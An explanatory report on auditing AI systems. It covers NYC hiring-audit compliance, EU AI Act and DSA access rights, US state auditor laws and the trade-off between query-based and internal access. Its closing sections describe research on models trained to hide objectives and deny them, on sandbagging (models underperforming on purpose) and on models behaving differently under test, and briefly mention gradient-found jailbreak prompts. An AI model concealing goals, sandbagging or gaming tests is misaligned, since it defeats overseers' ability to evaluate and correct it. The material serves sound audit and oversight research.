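The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover their tool, or might have hidden the audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for shops or warehouses.

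Some employers may also have kept their audits private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. This can be rational, because the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

The published results only partly support the suspicion that employers hide bad audits. Wright and colleagues found just nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386 measurements. But in the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, 53% of audits had at least one, so many employers and vendors did publish unflattering numbers. The two figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and an audit counts toward the 53% if any of them is below 0.8.

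### The Comptroller's review and changes in 2026

The city has done little to check employers' decisions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department.

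The gap between one problem and 17 suggests that even published documents went largely unchecked, although the 17 are only potential violations. Nobody could tell from the review how many employers had wrongly decided that the law did not cover them. According to DLA Piper, the department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. These would be more useful for identifying such employers, because an investigator could see how much weight recruiters give the score.

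The audit requirement itself seems not to have changed as of August 2026. In a briefing that month, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported amendments to the law in Illinois, but for New York City it reported the Comptroller's findings rather than amendments. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. A bill to create an AI watchdog had seven sponsors in May, according to Hoodline (2026).

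### Asking the people affected

Sewandono's Delft thesis proposes choosing the scope with a materiality assessment, a procedure for deciding which themes matter enough to audit. This approach depends on neither the auditee nor a law. Financial auditors have long used materiality to focus on the most important items, but Sewandono took the procedure from sustainability reporting, in which companies describe their effects on the environment and society. Companies deciding what to report face a similar problem, because there are many possible topics, no standard method, and interested parties who want different things.

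Sustainability reporting also provides a warning. Companies carry out the assessment themselves, and they commonly report on topics where they do well and omit those where they do badly. Sewandono therefore gives every step to the auditor, as one of the accountants interviewed for the thesis had advised:

1. Learn what the client does, what the system is for, how mature it is and whom it affects.
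2. Choose a perspective, such as the client's business, society or the environment.
3. Decide whom to ask, and how.
4. Ask them how important each theme is.
5. Select the most important themes and take the questions on them from the merged framework.

The method drops a step in which companies list their own topics, because the merged framework already has seven themes. People can rank these themes but not add others. The auditor also removes questions that do not apply, such as those about daily use when the system is still in development.

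### The Public Eye trial

Sewandono tried the method on Public Eye, a system that Amsterdam uses to count people in camera images at four locations. Crowd managers use the counts to prevent overcrowding, and anyone can look them up before a visit. The city offered to cooperate only under a contract and with the right to approve the findings, so Sewandono worked without the city and relied on public documents.

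Sewandono chose the perspective of the people on camera and interviewed 20 of them at one location, the Marineterrein, a former navy yard. Five came often because they lived or worked nearby, and 15 were occasional visitors. Each ranked the seven themes by importance to their own trust in the system, and Sewandono averaged the ranks. Sewandono removed the rankings of five people who contradicted their earlier answers, which made no significant difference to the result.

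Privacy and transparency ranked highest among both frequent and occasional visitors. Fairness was the third theme selected, while accountability and societal and environmental well-being ranked lowest. Sewandono kept three themes because two seemed too shallow and four too broad. The three themes contain 76 of the merged framework's 245 questions, so basing the selection on visitors' answers excluded more than two-thirds of the questions, including all 80 on technical robustness and safety.

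The trial ended with a list of questions. Nobody used the list to audit Public Eye, so there is no evidence that it would have led an auditor to the system's most serious problems.

### Who was missing from the sample

Sewandono identified nine groups with an interest in Public Eye but interviewed only two, for lack of time. Those left out included people at the other three locations and the crowd managers, who would know whether the counts are good enough to act on. People who avoid the Marineterrein because of the cameras were not there to be interviewed.

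Even in the small sample, visitors disagreed about robustness and safety, and this affected the scope. Frequent visitors ranked it third and occasional visitors ranked it fifth. Sewandono suggests that people who are on camera more often may worry more about the security of their data. The sample had three times as many occasional visitors as frequent ones, so their ranking counted for more in the average. An auditor who had interviewed mostly residents might have kept robustness and dropped fairness.

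Averages can also hide a serious concern that few people share. If two of 20 people rank fairness first because the system fails to count wheelchair users, and the other 18 rank it sixth, its average rank is (2 × 1 + 18 × 6) / 20 = 5.5, and it will probably miss the top three. Sewandono mentions giving groups different weights when they disagree, but leaves the auditor to choose the weights.

### Whether the public can rank risks it cannot see

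A visitor to the Marineterrein can see a camera and worry about privacy, but cannot tell whether the software undercounts people in a dense crowd. If it does, crowd managers might respond too late to danger. The method removed robustness and quality, the theme that covers this problem. Accountability may have ranked last for a similar reason. Interviewers had to explain it more often than the other themes, and Sewandono suspects that people ranked it low because they understood it least.

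Sewandono also doubts that fairness belonged in the audit's scope, arguing that Public Eye's design makes bias unlikely. That may be right, but Sewandono relied on public documents and did not test the system. An auditor who left out fairness for that reason would be assuming what the audit was supposed to investigate.

Experts also have a poor record of choosing what to test. Raji and colleagues report that internal auditors sometimes focus on what is easiest to measure, and that critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of emphasising fairness while neglecting harder subjects, such as privacy and whether a product works. NIST had the expertise and access to test facial recognition for differences between demographic groups, but its regular tests did not measure them before 2019. For years it missed that facial recognition could misidentify Asian and African American people 100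 times as often as white men. It changed its tests after an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, published its own audit.

The comparison suggests asking visitors how much a given harm would matter to them, and asking auditors, who are better placed to estimate it, how likely the harm is. Sewandono recommends focus groups for future assessments because an auditor could explain the themes, ask about contradictory answers and control who takes part. This would help people understand risks they cannot see, but it would also give the auditor more opportunity to steer their answers.

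Affected people can also influence the scope through complaints, which do not require anyone to rank abstract themes. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would perform at later inspections. But residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to complain about the state of their streets, so auditors who follow complaints may overlook the people with the most cause to complain. Complaints also depend on people noticing the harm, and an applicant whom the ranking model places 201st will probably never learn that the software caused the rejection.

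## What the law lets auditors see

An auditor working under a contract sees only what the auditee has agreed to show. To see more, the auditor needs a law that obliges the auditee to cooperate. Some laws, such as New York City's Local Law 144, require audits without imposing that obligation.

The EU's AI Act gives official assessors and regulators strong rights to data and documents. In most cases, it lets them see a model's parameters or source code only after other checks have failed. For hiring software, these rights will have no practical effect until December 2027. The EU's Digital Services Act gives hired auditors broad access to the largest online platforms. California's new law on verification organisations sets rules for auditors but gives them no right of access.

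### Assessment by the developer or by a notified body

The AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including filtering or ranking job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must show that it meets requirements on subjects such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. This procedure, called a conformity assessment, has two main versions.

Under Annex VI of the Act, the developer assesses itself, with no outsider involved. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it built the system as documented. The developer of the applicant-ranking model would use this version because the Act prescribes it for all the listed high-risk uses except biometric ones, such as facial recognition.

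Under Annex VII, a notified body does the assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a body officially recognised to carry out third-party testing, certification and inspection. According to the German testing and standards organisation VDE, developers of biometric systems must use a notified body when no recognised technical standards or specifications are available. Otherwise, they can choose self-assessment if they apply the standards in full.

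The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* gives the notified body access in roughly this order:

1. It reads the technical documentation, examines the quality management system, and can visit the premises where the developer designs and tests its systems.
2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate.
3. It can ask for more evidence or more tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
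4. It can see the trained model and the relevant parameters, but only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons for its request.

On the seven-level scale of Koshiyama and colleagues, an auditor can query the model before seeing the data. Annex VII allows access to the data first and treats the model's parameters as more sensitive. An assessor of a hiring model would therefore see thousands of people's applications before seeing any of the model's weights.

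A notified body can also refuse a certificate, which gives its findings consequences that many audits lack. If the problem is the training data, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again.

The same rights to data, tests and models will apply to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. These rights matter only where the law on the product requires an outside assessor. The Omnibus states that a manufacturer does not have to hire such an assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

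### What national authorities can demand

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law. They can inspect an AI system once it is on the market, even if only its developer has assessed it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, developers of high-risk systems must give these authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as the authorities need it for their work.

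Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Its tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents must also have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

Article 74 does not mention weights, and a neural network's source code may reveal little without them. To get the weights, an authority would have to argue that they count as documentation or rely on its general powers to demand technical information. It can also test the system from the outside, because general EU product law lets it obtain samples, even under a false identity, and reverse-engineer them.

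Many developers also build on somebody else's language model. If the applicant-ranking model were built this way, its developer might be unable to answer an authority's questions about the underlying model. Under Article 75(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an authority that has made every appropriate effort to get the information can ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

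Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, have weaker powers. Since the Omnibus, they request documents through the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the developer or user of the system if necessary. If the documents do not establish whether someone has broken the law, the body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

### The AI Office's powers over AI systems

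The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and regulated products. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. A hiring tool could fall into either group.

For these systems, the AI Office has all the powers of a national authority, including the conditional right to source code. It can also order a company to give access to its AI system, explain it, and keep any data and documents that might serve as evidence. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and record their answers. The investigators at OpenAI and the auditors of the Dutch government's algorithms depended much more on the goodwill of the people they asked.

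A company can ignore what the Act calls a "simple request" for information, although any answer it gives must not be false. It cannot lawfully ignore a formal decision, and if it does, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €365 million a year, that is up to €50,000 a day.

The AI Office can order a company to provide access to a system without first trying other means. It is unclear whether the Office could use such an order to obtain source code or weights without meeting the stricter conditions in Article 74. A company would presumably argue that the specific rule on source code takes priority.

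### Why the deepest access comes last

The rule that auditors must first exhaust less intrusive methods protects trade secrets and limits how many copies of a model's weights or code leave the developer, where they could be stolen. It also spares developers from handing over code when the test data would have been enough. The rule is a compromise between regulators and companies such as Google, which had questioned the need for access to source code.

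A market surveillance authority can ask for source code if other checks "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". A notified body must show that other means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient" before it can see the model. Read literally, the authority needs to establish only one of these conditions, while the notified body needs to establish both.

The rule works well when the earlier checks leave an obvious gap. If the developer has not documented why the model marks down applicants with career breaks, the assessor has good reason to ask for more. But the earlier checks may look satisfactory and still miss something, as the input tests did when they failed to detect a language model's hidden knowledge in experiments by Che and colleagues. An assessor who had run only those tests would have had little reason to call them insufficient.

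The swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service's algorithm pose a similar problem. An assessor could reply that checks based on documents are always insufficient to prove that the code matches the documents. If regulators and courts accept this argument, the condition is easy to meet. If they first require evidence of a specific fault, assessors will rarely see the code of a system whose faults are well hidden.

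### Evaluations of general-purpose models

The Commission has the deepest access to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its first tool is a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement. Companies that do not respond or that supply misleading information face fines.

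*Article 92* then allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself. It can do so to check whether a company is complying with the Act, but only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. That condition doesn't apply in this case, although the Office must consult a board of member states' representatives and give reasons for its request.

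Article 92 mentions access through an API or other technical means, "including source code". Those words left open whether the Commission could ask for weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles the question. The access may include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it is running
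- every level of access that the company's own employees have

Casper and colleagues would call this white-box access with some outside-the-box access. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

It also covers ways a company could obstruct an evaluation while formally allowing it. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds so that a slow API does not delay evaluators. It can also make the company turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do and so reveal their test questions.

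The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. Many people gained their experience of testing frontier models by working with those developers. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but if applied strictly, it could leave the Commission with few candidates.

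The European Commission may rarely use these powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. Companies have a strong reason to cooperate in these discussions, because the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or order them to withdraw a model.

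### External evaluators under the code of practice

The AI Act gives independent evaluators no right of their own to test a general-purpose model. Their access comes from the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The European Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed it.

The code asks signatories to test their most capable models and to have qualified outsiders evaluate them too. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company should give a suitable number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators should also see the model's chain of thought, if it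 has one.

A version with few safeguards is useful because it shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. But the code does not define "appropriate" access, so a company could plausibly follow it without giving any outsider access to the weights. The Commission could still demand the weights for its own evaluation.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments took effect, six days before the requirements for hiring software and similar systems were due to start. According to the Omnibus, those requirements were delayed partly because technical standards were late and partly because member states were slow to set up the bodies that would assess conformity.

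| Rules | Date they start to apply |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

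The Omnibus did not postpone Article 74, so authorities already formally have rights to data and source code. But those rights cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, so authorities will have no high-risk hiring systems to inspect until December 2027.

Some systems may remain exempt for much longer, because the requirements will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. If the developer sells the applicant-ranking model to private employers before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, authorities may never gain these rights over it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the same exemption and the 2030 deadline for systems that public authorities use.

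The AI Act originally allowed developers of high-risk systems to process data on ethnicity and other subjects that the GDPR restricts, if this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. The extension already applies and could help with fairness audits. For example, the retail chain could check its own rankings for ethnic bias if anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough.

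The permission applies only if the organisation does not transmit the data to other parties or let them access it. This may keep independent auditors out, though it is uncertain whether an auditor under contract counts as another party. If so, the auditor could write the test, but the retail chain would have to run it and report the result. Alternatively, a statistics agency could match the records, as in the DUO audit.

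### Auditors and researchers under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their recommendation and moderation software is often AI, so audits under this law are partly AI audits. The law can also apply to software that selects which jobs people see, because LinkedIn is one of the platforms.

Under Article 37, each of these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit checks whether the company is meeting its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions, and it must not hamper or unduly influence their work. Auditors can ask for data or an explanation of an algorithm without first going through all the documents.

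The company still chooses its auditor, which risks leniency, and the two may disagree about what is "relevant". But if auditors could not examine something or reach an opinion, Article 37 requires their report to explain why. The company must publish the report, though it may remove confidential information. Local Law 144 does not require employers to publish anything comparable.

Article 40 gives access to people the platform has not hired. Regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance and require the company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Researchers can apply for non-public data through the national regulator in the country where the platform is based. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Their research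 must concern systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them.

The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request, either because it lacks the data or because disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide suitable data. The regulator decides, so a platform cannot refuse simply because it dislikes the research question.

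Article 40 also lets qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, use data that is public on the platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to this data.

### US state laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes them as a framework for third-party audits. The laws mainly determine who counts as a trustworthy auditor.

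The first law, SB 813, creates a category of state-approved auditor called an independent verification organisation. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria, which must cover the auditor's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company it assesses. The company may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result.

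SB 813 does not require a developer to show an auditor its data, documents or model. The statute also states that it does not require anyone to hire an approved auditor or undergo an audit. Approved auditors must report each year on their methods and funding, but not on how much access their clients gave them. Readers of those reports may therefore be unable to tell whether an auditor examined the model or only policy documents.

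The law could still lead to deeper access indirectly. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to allow a thorough audit, because a court is unlikely to give much weight to one in which the auditor saw almost nothing.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors.

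An earlier California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators.

Illinois goes further by requiring developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year, under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that auditors need access to a developer's internal systems to verify its safety procedures, but the access requirements it reports from the Illinois act concern the audit results. A duty to be audited gives auditors some leverage, since a developer that refuses all cooperation will have no audit to show. But that duty alone does not determine whether auditors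 can examine the model or only the paperwork.

Virginia has so far ordered only a study. The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia legislators to consider a licensing system for auditors in early 2027. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If so, the new bills will have to specify what access auditors get, which SB 813 leaves to contracts.

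### Access rights compared

The table compares the rights in the two EU laws and the code of practice with the position under SB 813.

| Law | Auditor | System | Data | Records | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex VI | None; the developer assesses itself | No outside access | No outside access | No outside access | Standard route for hiring software |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Notified body | Own tests; trained model and parameters as a last resort | Training, validation and test data | Technical documentation and quality management records | For the model, other reasonable means exhausted and insufficient |
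| AI Act, Article 74 | National authority | Samples to test; source code as a last resort | Training, validation and test data | All documentation | For source code, other checks exhausted or insufficient |
| AI Act, Article 75a | AI Office | Access and explanations by order | Same as Article 74 | Business records and answers from staff | Developer also made the underlying model, or the system is part of a very large platform |
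| AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office or its experts | Weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Whatever the evaluation needs | Information requested under Article 91 | For compliance checks, that information was insufficient; for systemic risk, no such condition |
| Code of practice | External evaluators | Most capable version and version with fewest safeguards | No fixed minimum | Chain of thought, if available | Company has signed the code and no exception applies |
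| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Audit firm that the platform hires | Whatever is relevant to the audit | All relevant data | Answers to questions, and access to premises | Yearly audit of a very large platform or search engine |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers | No general right | Non-public data in the approved request | Only if the approved request covers them | Research on systemic risks in the EU |
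| California, SB 813 | Independent verification organisation | No right | No right | No right | Depends on the contract |

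## Whether testing from outside is enough

Under the EU's AI Act, an assessor can usually see a model's parameters or source code only after other checks have proved insufficient. Whether that order is sensible depends on how often queries and documents miss serious faults. Experiments so far suggest that queries can find common faults in simple models very well but are unreliable when a model behaves differently under test. Access to a model's internals has helped in some experiments, but in others it made no difference or hurt.

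### The case for inspecting the model

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs both white-box access and thorough access to records. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who can only submit queries has to guess which ones matter.
2. Some serious failures occur only on inputs that nobody would think of trying.
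3. An auditor who can inspect the model can find some of these failures without guessing the input.
4. Records reveal causes and decisions that do not appear in any output.
5. A rigorous audit therefore needs the model's internals and its records.

Step 1 is hard to dispute, and good examples support step 2. Search methods that use gradients often produce prompts that look like gibberish, which a human tester would almost never write. These prompts are a risk even though ordinary users can't see a closed model's gradients. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people who used the gradients of a freely available model to find a prompt and then tried it on the closed one.

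Step 3 is weaker. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' political views. An auditor could hold thousands of conversations without seeing any pandering, but the chatbot might still do it in the next one. With white-box access, the auditor could try to train a classifier to detect a user's politics from the signals inside the model. If the classifier fails, the information may be absent, in which case the model can't be using it, or the classifier may just be poor. The 2024 paper acknowledges that such methods are imperfect and that nobody had worked out how to analyse large models thoroughly.

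When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an auditor outside the system cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters a lot if somebody later removes the filter. Examining the training data can be just as informative. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found child-abuse-related content that earlier users had overlooked.

### The case for starting with queries

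Cen and Alur start from a different requirement, that an audit should produce evidence about the particular system people will use. They compare several things a developer could show an auditor and conclude that most do not provide such evidence.

| What the auditor sees | What it can reveal | Does it establish how the finished model behaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether a group is under-represented | No, because developers can train very different models on the same data |
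| Training procedure | What the training rewards | No, because the result also depends on the data and the starting weights |
| Architecture without weights | Which components the system has and how they connect | No, because models with the same architecture can behave differently |
| Trained model, through queries | What the model does with each input | Yes, for the inputs the auditor tries |

They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the weakest kind of access to the trained model. Their other reasons are practical. Queries expose fewer trade secrets, and an auditor can use them before release to test situations that have not arisen yet. The same test works on many systems, so it need not change whenever a developer changes a system's architecture.

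Queries also work better on software than on people. If an auditor asked a company's recruiters to rate a set of test applications, the recruiters could pretend to be fairer than they are. Cen and Alur go further and describe what an auditor finds by querying a system as "guaranteed to be faithful" to its real behaviour. This is their most doubtful claim, because a developer could give the auditor a different version of the model, and some models may behave differently when an input looks like a test. Their paper leaves to future work how to make sure that audit evidence matches behaviour after release.

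### An audit as a hypothesis test

To decide when an auditor needs more than queries, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. They write a requirement as a function *g* of the model *f*, and the model complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For a limit on the difference between men's and women's selection rates, the function is

*g*(*f*) = |men's selection rate − women's selection rate| − η

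where η (eta) is the largest gap the rule allows. The auditor then needs evidence, a rule for turning it into a verdict, a tolerance for wrong verdicts, and assumptions about where the evidence came from.

Suppose η is 5 percentage points. The auditor has the applicant-ranking model score applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and it selects 380 of the men and 310 of the women. The measured gap is 38% − 31% = 7 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

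√(0.38 × 0.62 / 1,000 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the starting assumption, the margin is 1.645 × 2.1, or about 3.5 points. If the law presumes that the model complies, the auditor can declare a violation only when the measured gap is above 5 + 3.5 = 8.5 points. If the law presumes a violation, the developer has to show a gap below 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 points. The model in the example would therefore pass under the first presumption and fail under the second, on the same evidence.

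| Applicants per group | Measured gap that establishes a violation | Measured gap that establishes compliance | Chance of catching a true gap of 7 points, if the law presumes compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Above 8.5 points | Below 1.5 points | 24% |
| 10,000 | Above 6.1 points | Below 3.9 points | 91% |

The presumption also affects how much access a developer will offer. If the law presumes compliance, a developer with something to hide benefits from releasing as little data as possible, but if it presumes a violation, the developer needs to provide enough data to clear itself. New York City's Local Law 144 requires enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but doesn't specify the presumption. Cen and Alur point out that this requirement can be impossible to meet, because a test can produce significant evidence against the starting assumption but never for it. If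 the law presumes that hiring tools are fair, the audit of a fair tool should not produce a significant result, however much data the employer supplies.

Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor needs more than black-box access to check selection rates, provided the auditor knows what real applications look like. But one of their other examples is a limit on the worst output a model could give for any input in some set. An auditor can show by querying a model that it breaks such a limit, but not that it meets it, so for that requirement their framework supports the argument for inspecting the model.

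The calculation also covers only one requirement at a time. If an auditor tests 20 independent requirements and accepts up to a 5% chance of a false accusation on each, the chance of accusing a fully compliant developer of at least one violation can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Cen and Alur acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

### How far the two papers disagree

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions, show whether it followed good practice, or explain to a rejected applicant what went wrong. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. Its data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and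 Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company reconsider. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that deep access does not guarantee a good audit.

Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues over who has to justify a departure from the default level of access. Cen and Alur would have the auditor start with queries and ask for more access when the claim being tested requires it. They worry that overly broad access could damage a developer's competitive position, and that nobody can run audits on a large scale if each has to be tailored to one system's internals. Casper and colleagues worry that black-box audits will become the permanent norm simply because they came first. They also think a weak audit can be worse than none, since it may lead regulators and the public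 to stop looking.

The two approaches would probably lead to similar audits if the developer of the applicant-ranking model claimed only that men and women reach the top 200 at similar rates. But if the developer claimed that no applicant could trick the model, an auditor who only queried it would have little basis for agreeing.

### Language models with planted secrets

Researchers can compare levels of access by planting a secret in a model and checking whether auditors find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a 2025 exercise of this kind, for which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored it and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors detected the hidden objective.

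This shows that such audits can succeed, but four teams are too few to measure the value of access. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team with the least access would still have a one in four chance of being the one that failed. Teams also differ in skill and luck. The same people could not repeat the audit because they already knew the answer.

Because auditors are in short supply, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 secret behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. This standard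 is generous because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was correct.

| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Automatically generated prompts for plain text that the model continues | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Automatically generated prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | Black-box | 53.2% |
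| Automatically generated openings that the model's answer must start with | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Changes to internal signals meant to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The best white-box tools did better than the honesty tool in the table, but none did as well as the best black-box tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had gone through the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger kind, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

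The agent often had useful evidence and failed to use it. One tool that reads a model's internals picked up signals related to programming competitions in a model that secretly cheated on programming tests. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. The honesty tool led models to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other cases, white-box tools helped a lot. The agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 14 of 16 when it could use a tool that describes internal signals in words. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two black-box tools.

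The experiment shows that current white-box tools add little for this particular investigator, but Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better. The planted behaviours may also differ from faults that arise by accident. Nor does the experiment show that an ordinary chat window is enough, since the three best tools all required control over the format of the model's input or the start of its answer. An audit agreement would have to provide for that control.

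### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that does badly on a test of dangerous skills may lack the skills, or it may be concealing them, which is called "sandbagging". *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game organised mainly by the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests. The other three were harmless but behaved oddly in ways that could arouse suspicion. A second team had to tell the two groups apart.

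In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal signals. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly labelling all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They identified the sandbagging model they had missed, but still got only two of the five right, the same score they would have had by labelling every model as sandbagging.

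The auditors had relied too heavily on transcripts and prompts. The probes correctly flagged one model but also raised false alarms, and the auditors struggled to tell when to trust them. Training was the most effective method. A single correct worked example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. However, training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a better score afterward did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

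Restoring a model's full performance may be enough for a regulator who wants to know how dangerous the model is, but an auditor needs more to show that the model had been hiding something. The rise from one correct verdict to two is weak evidence for deeper access, since the same team had already spent weeks of combined working time on the same models. Taylor and colleagues also say that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few for statistical conclusions. Still, the result undermines the idea that a model's answers to an auditor's queries must match its behaviour elsewhere.

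### A test where queries were enough

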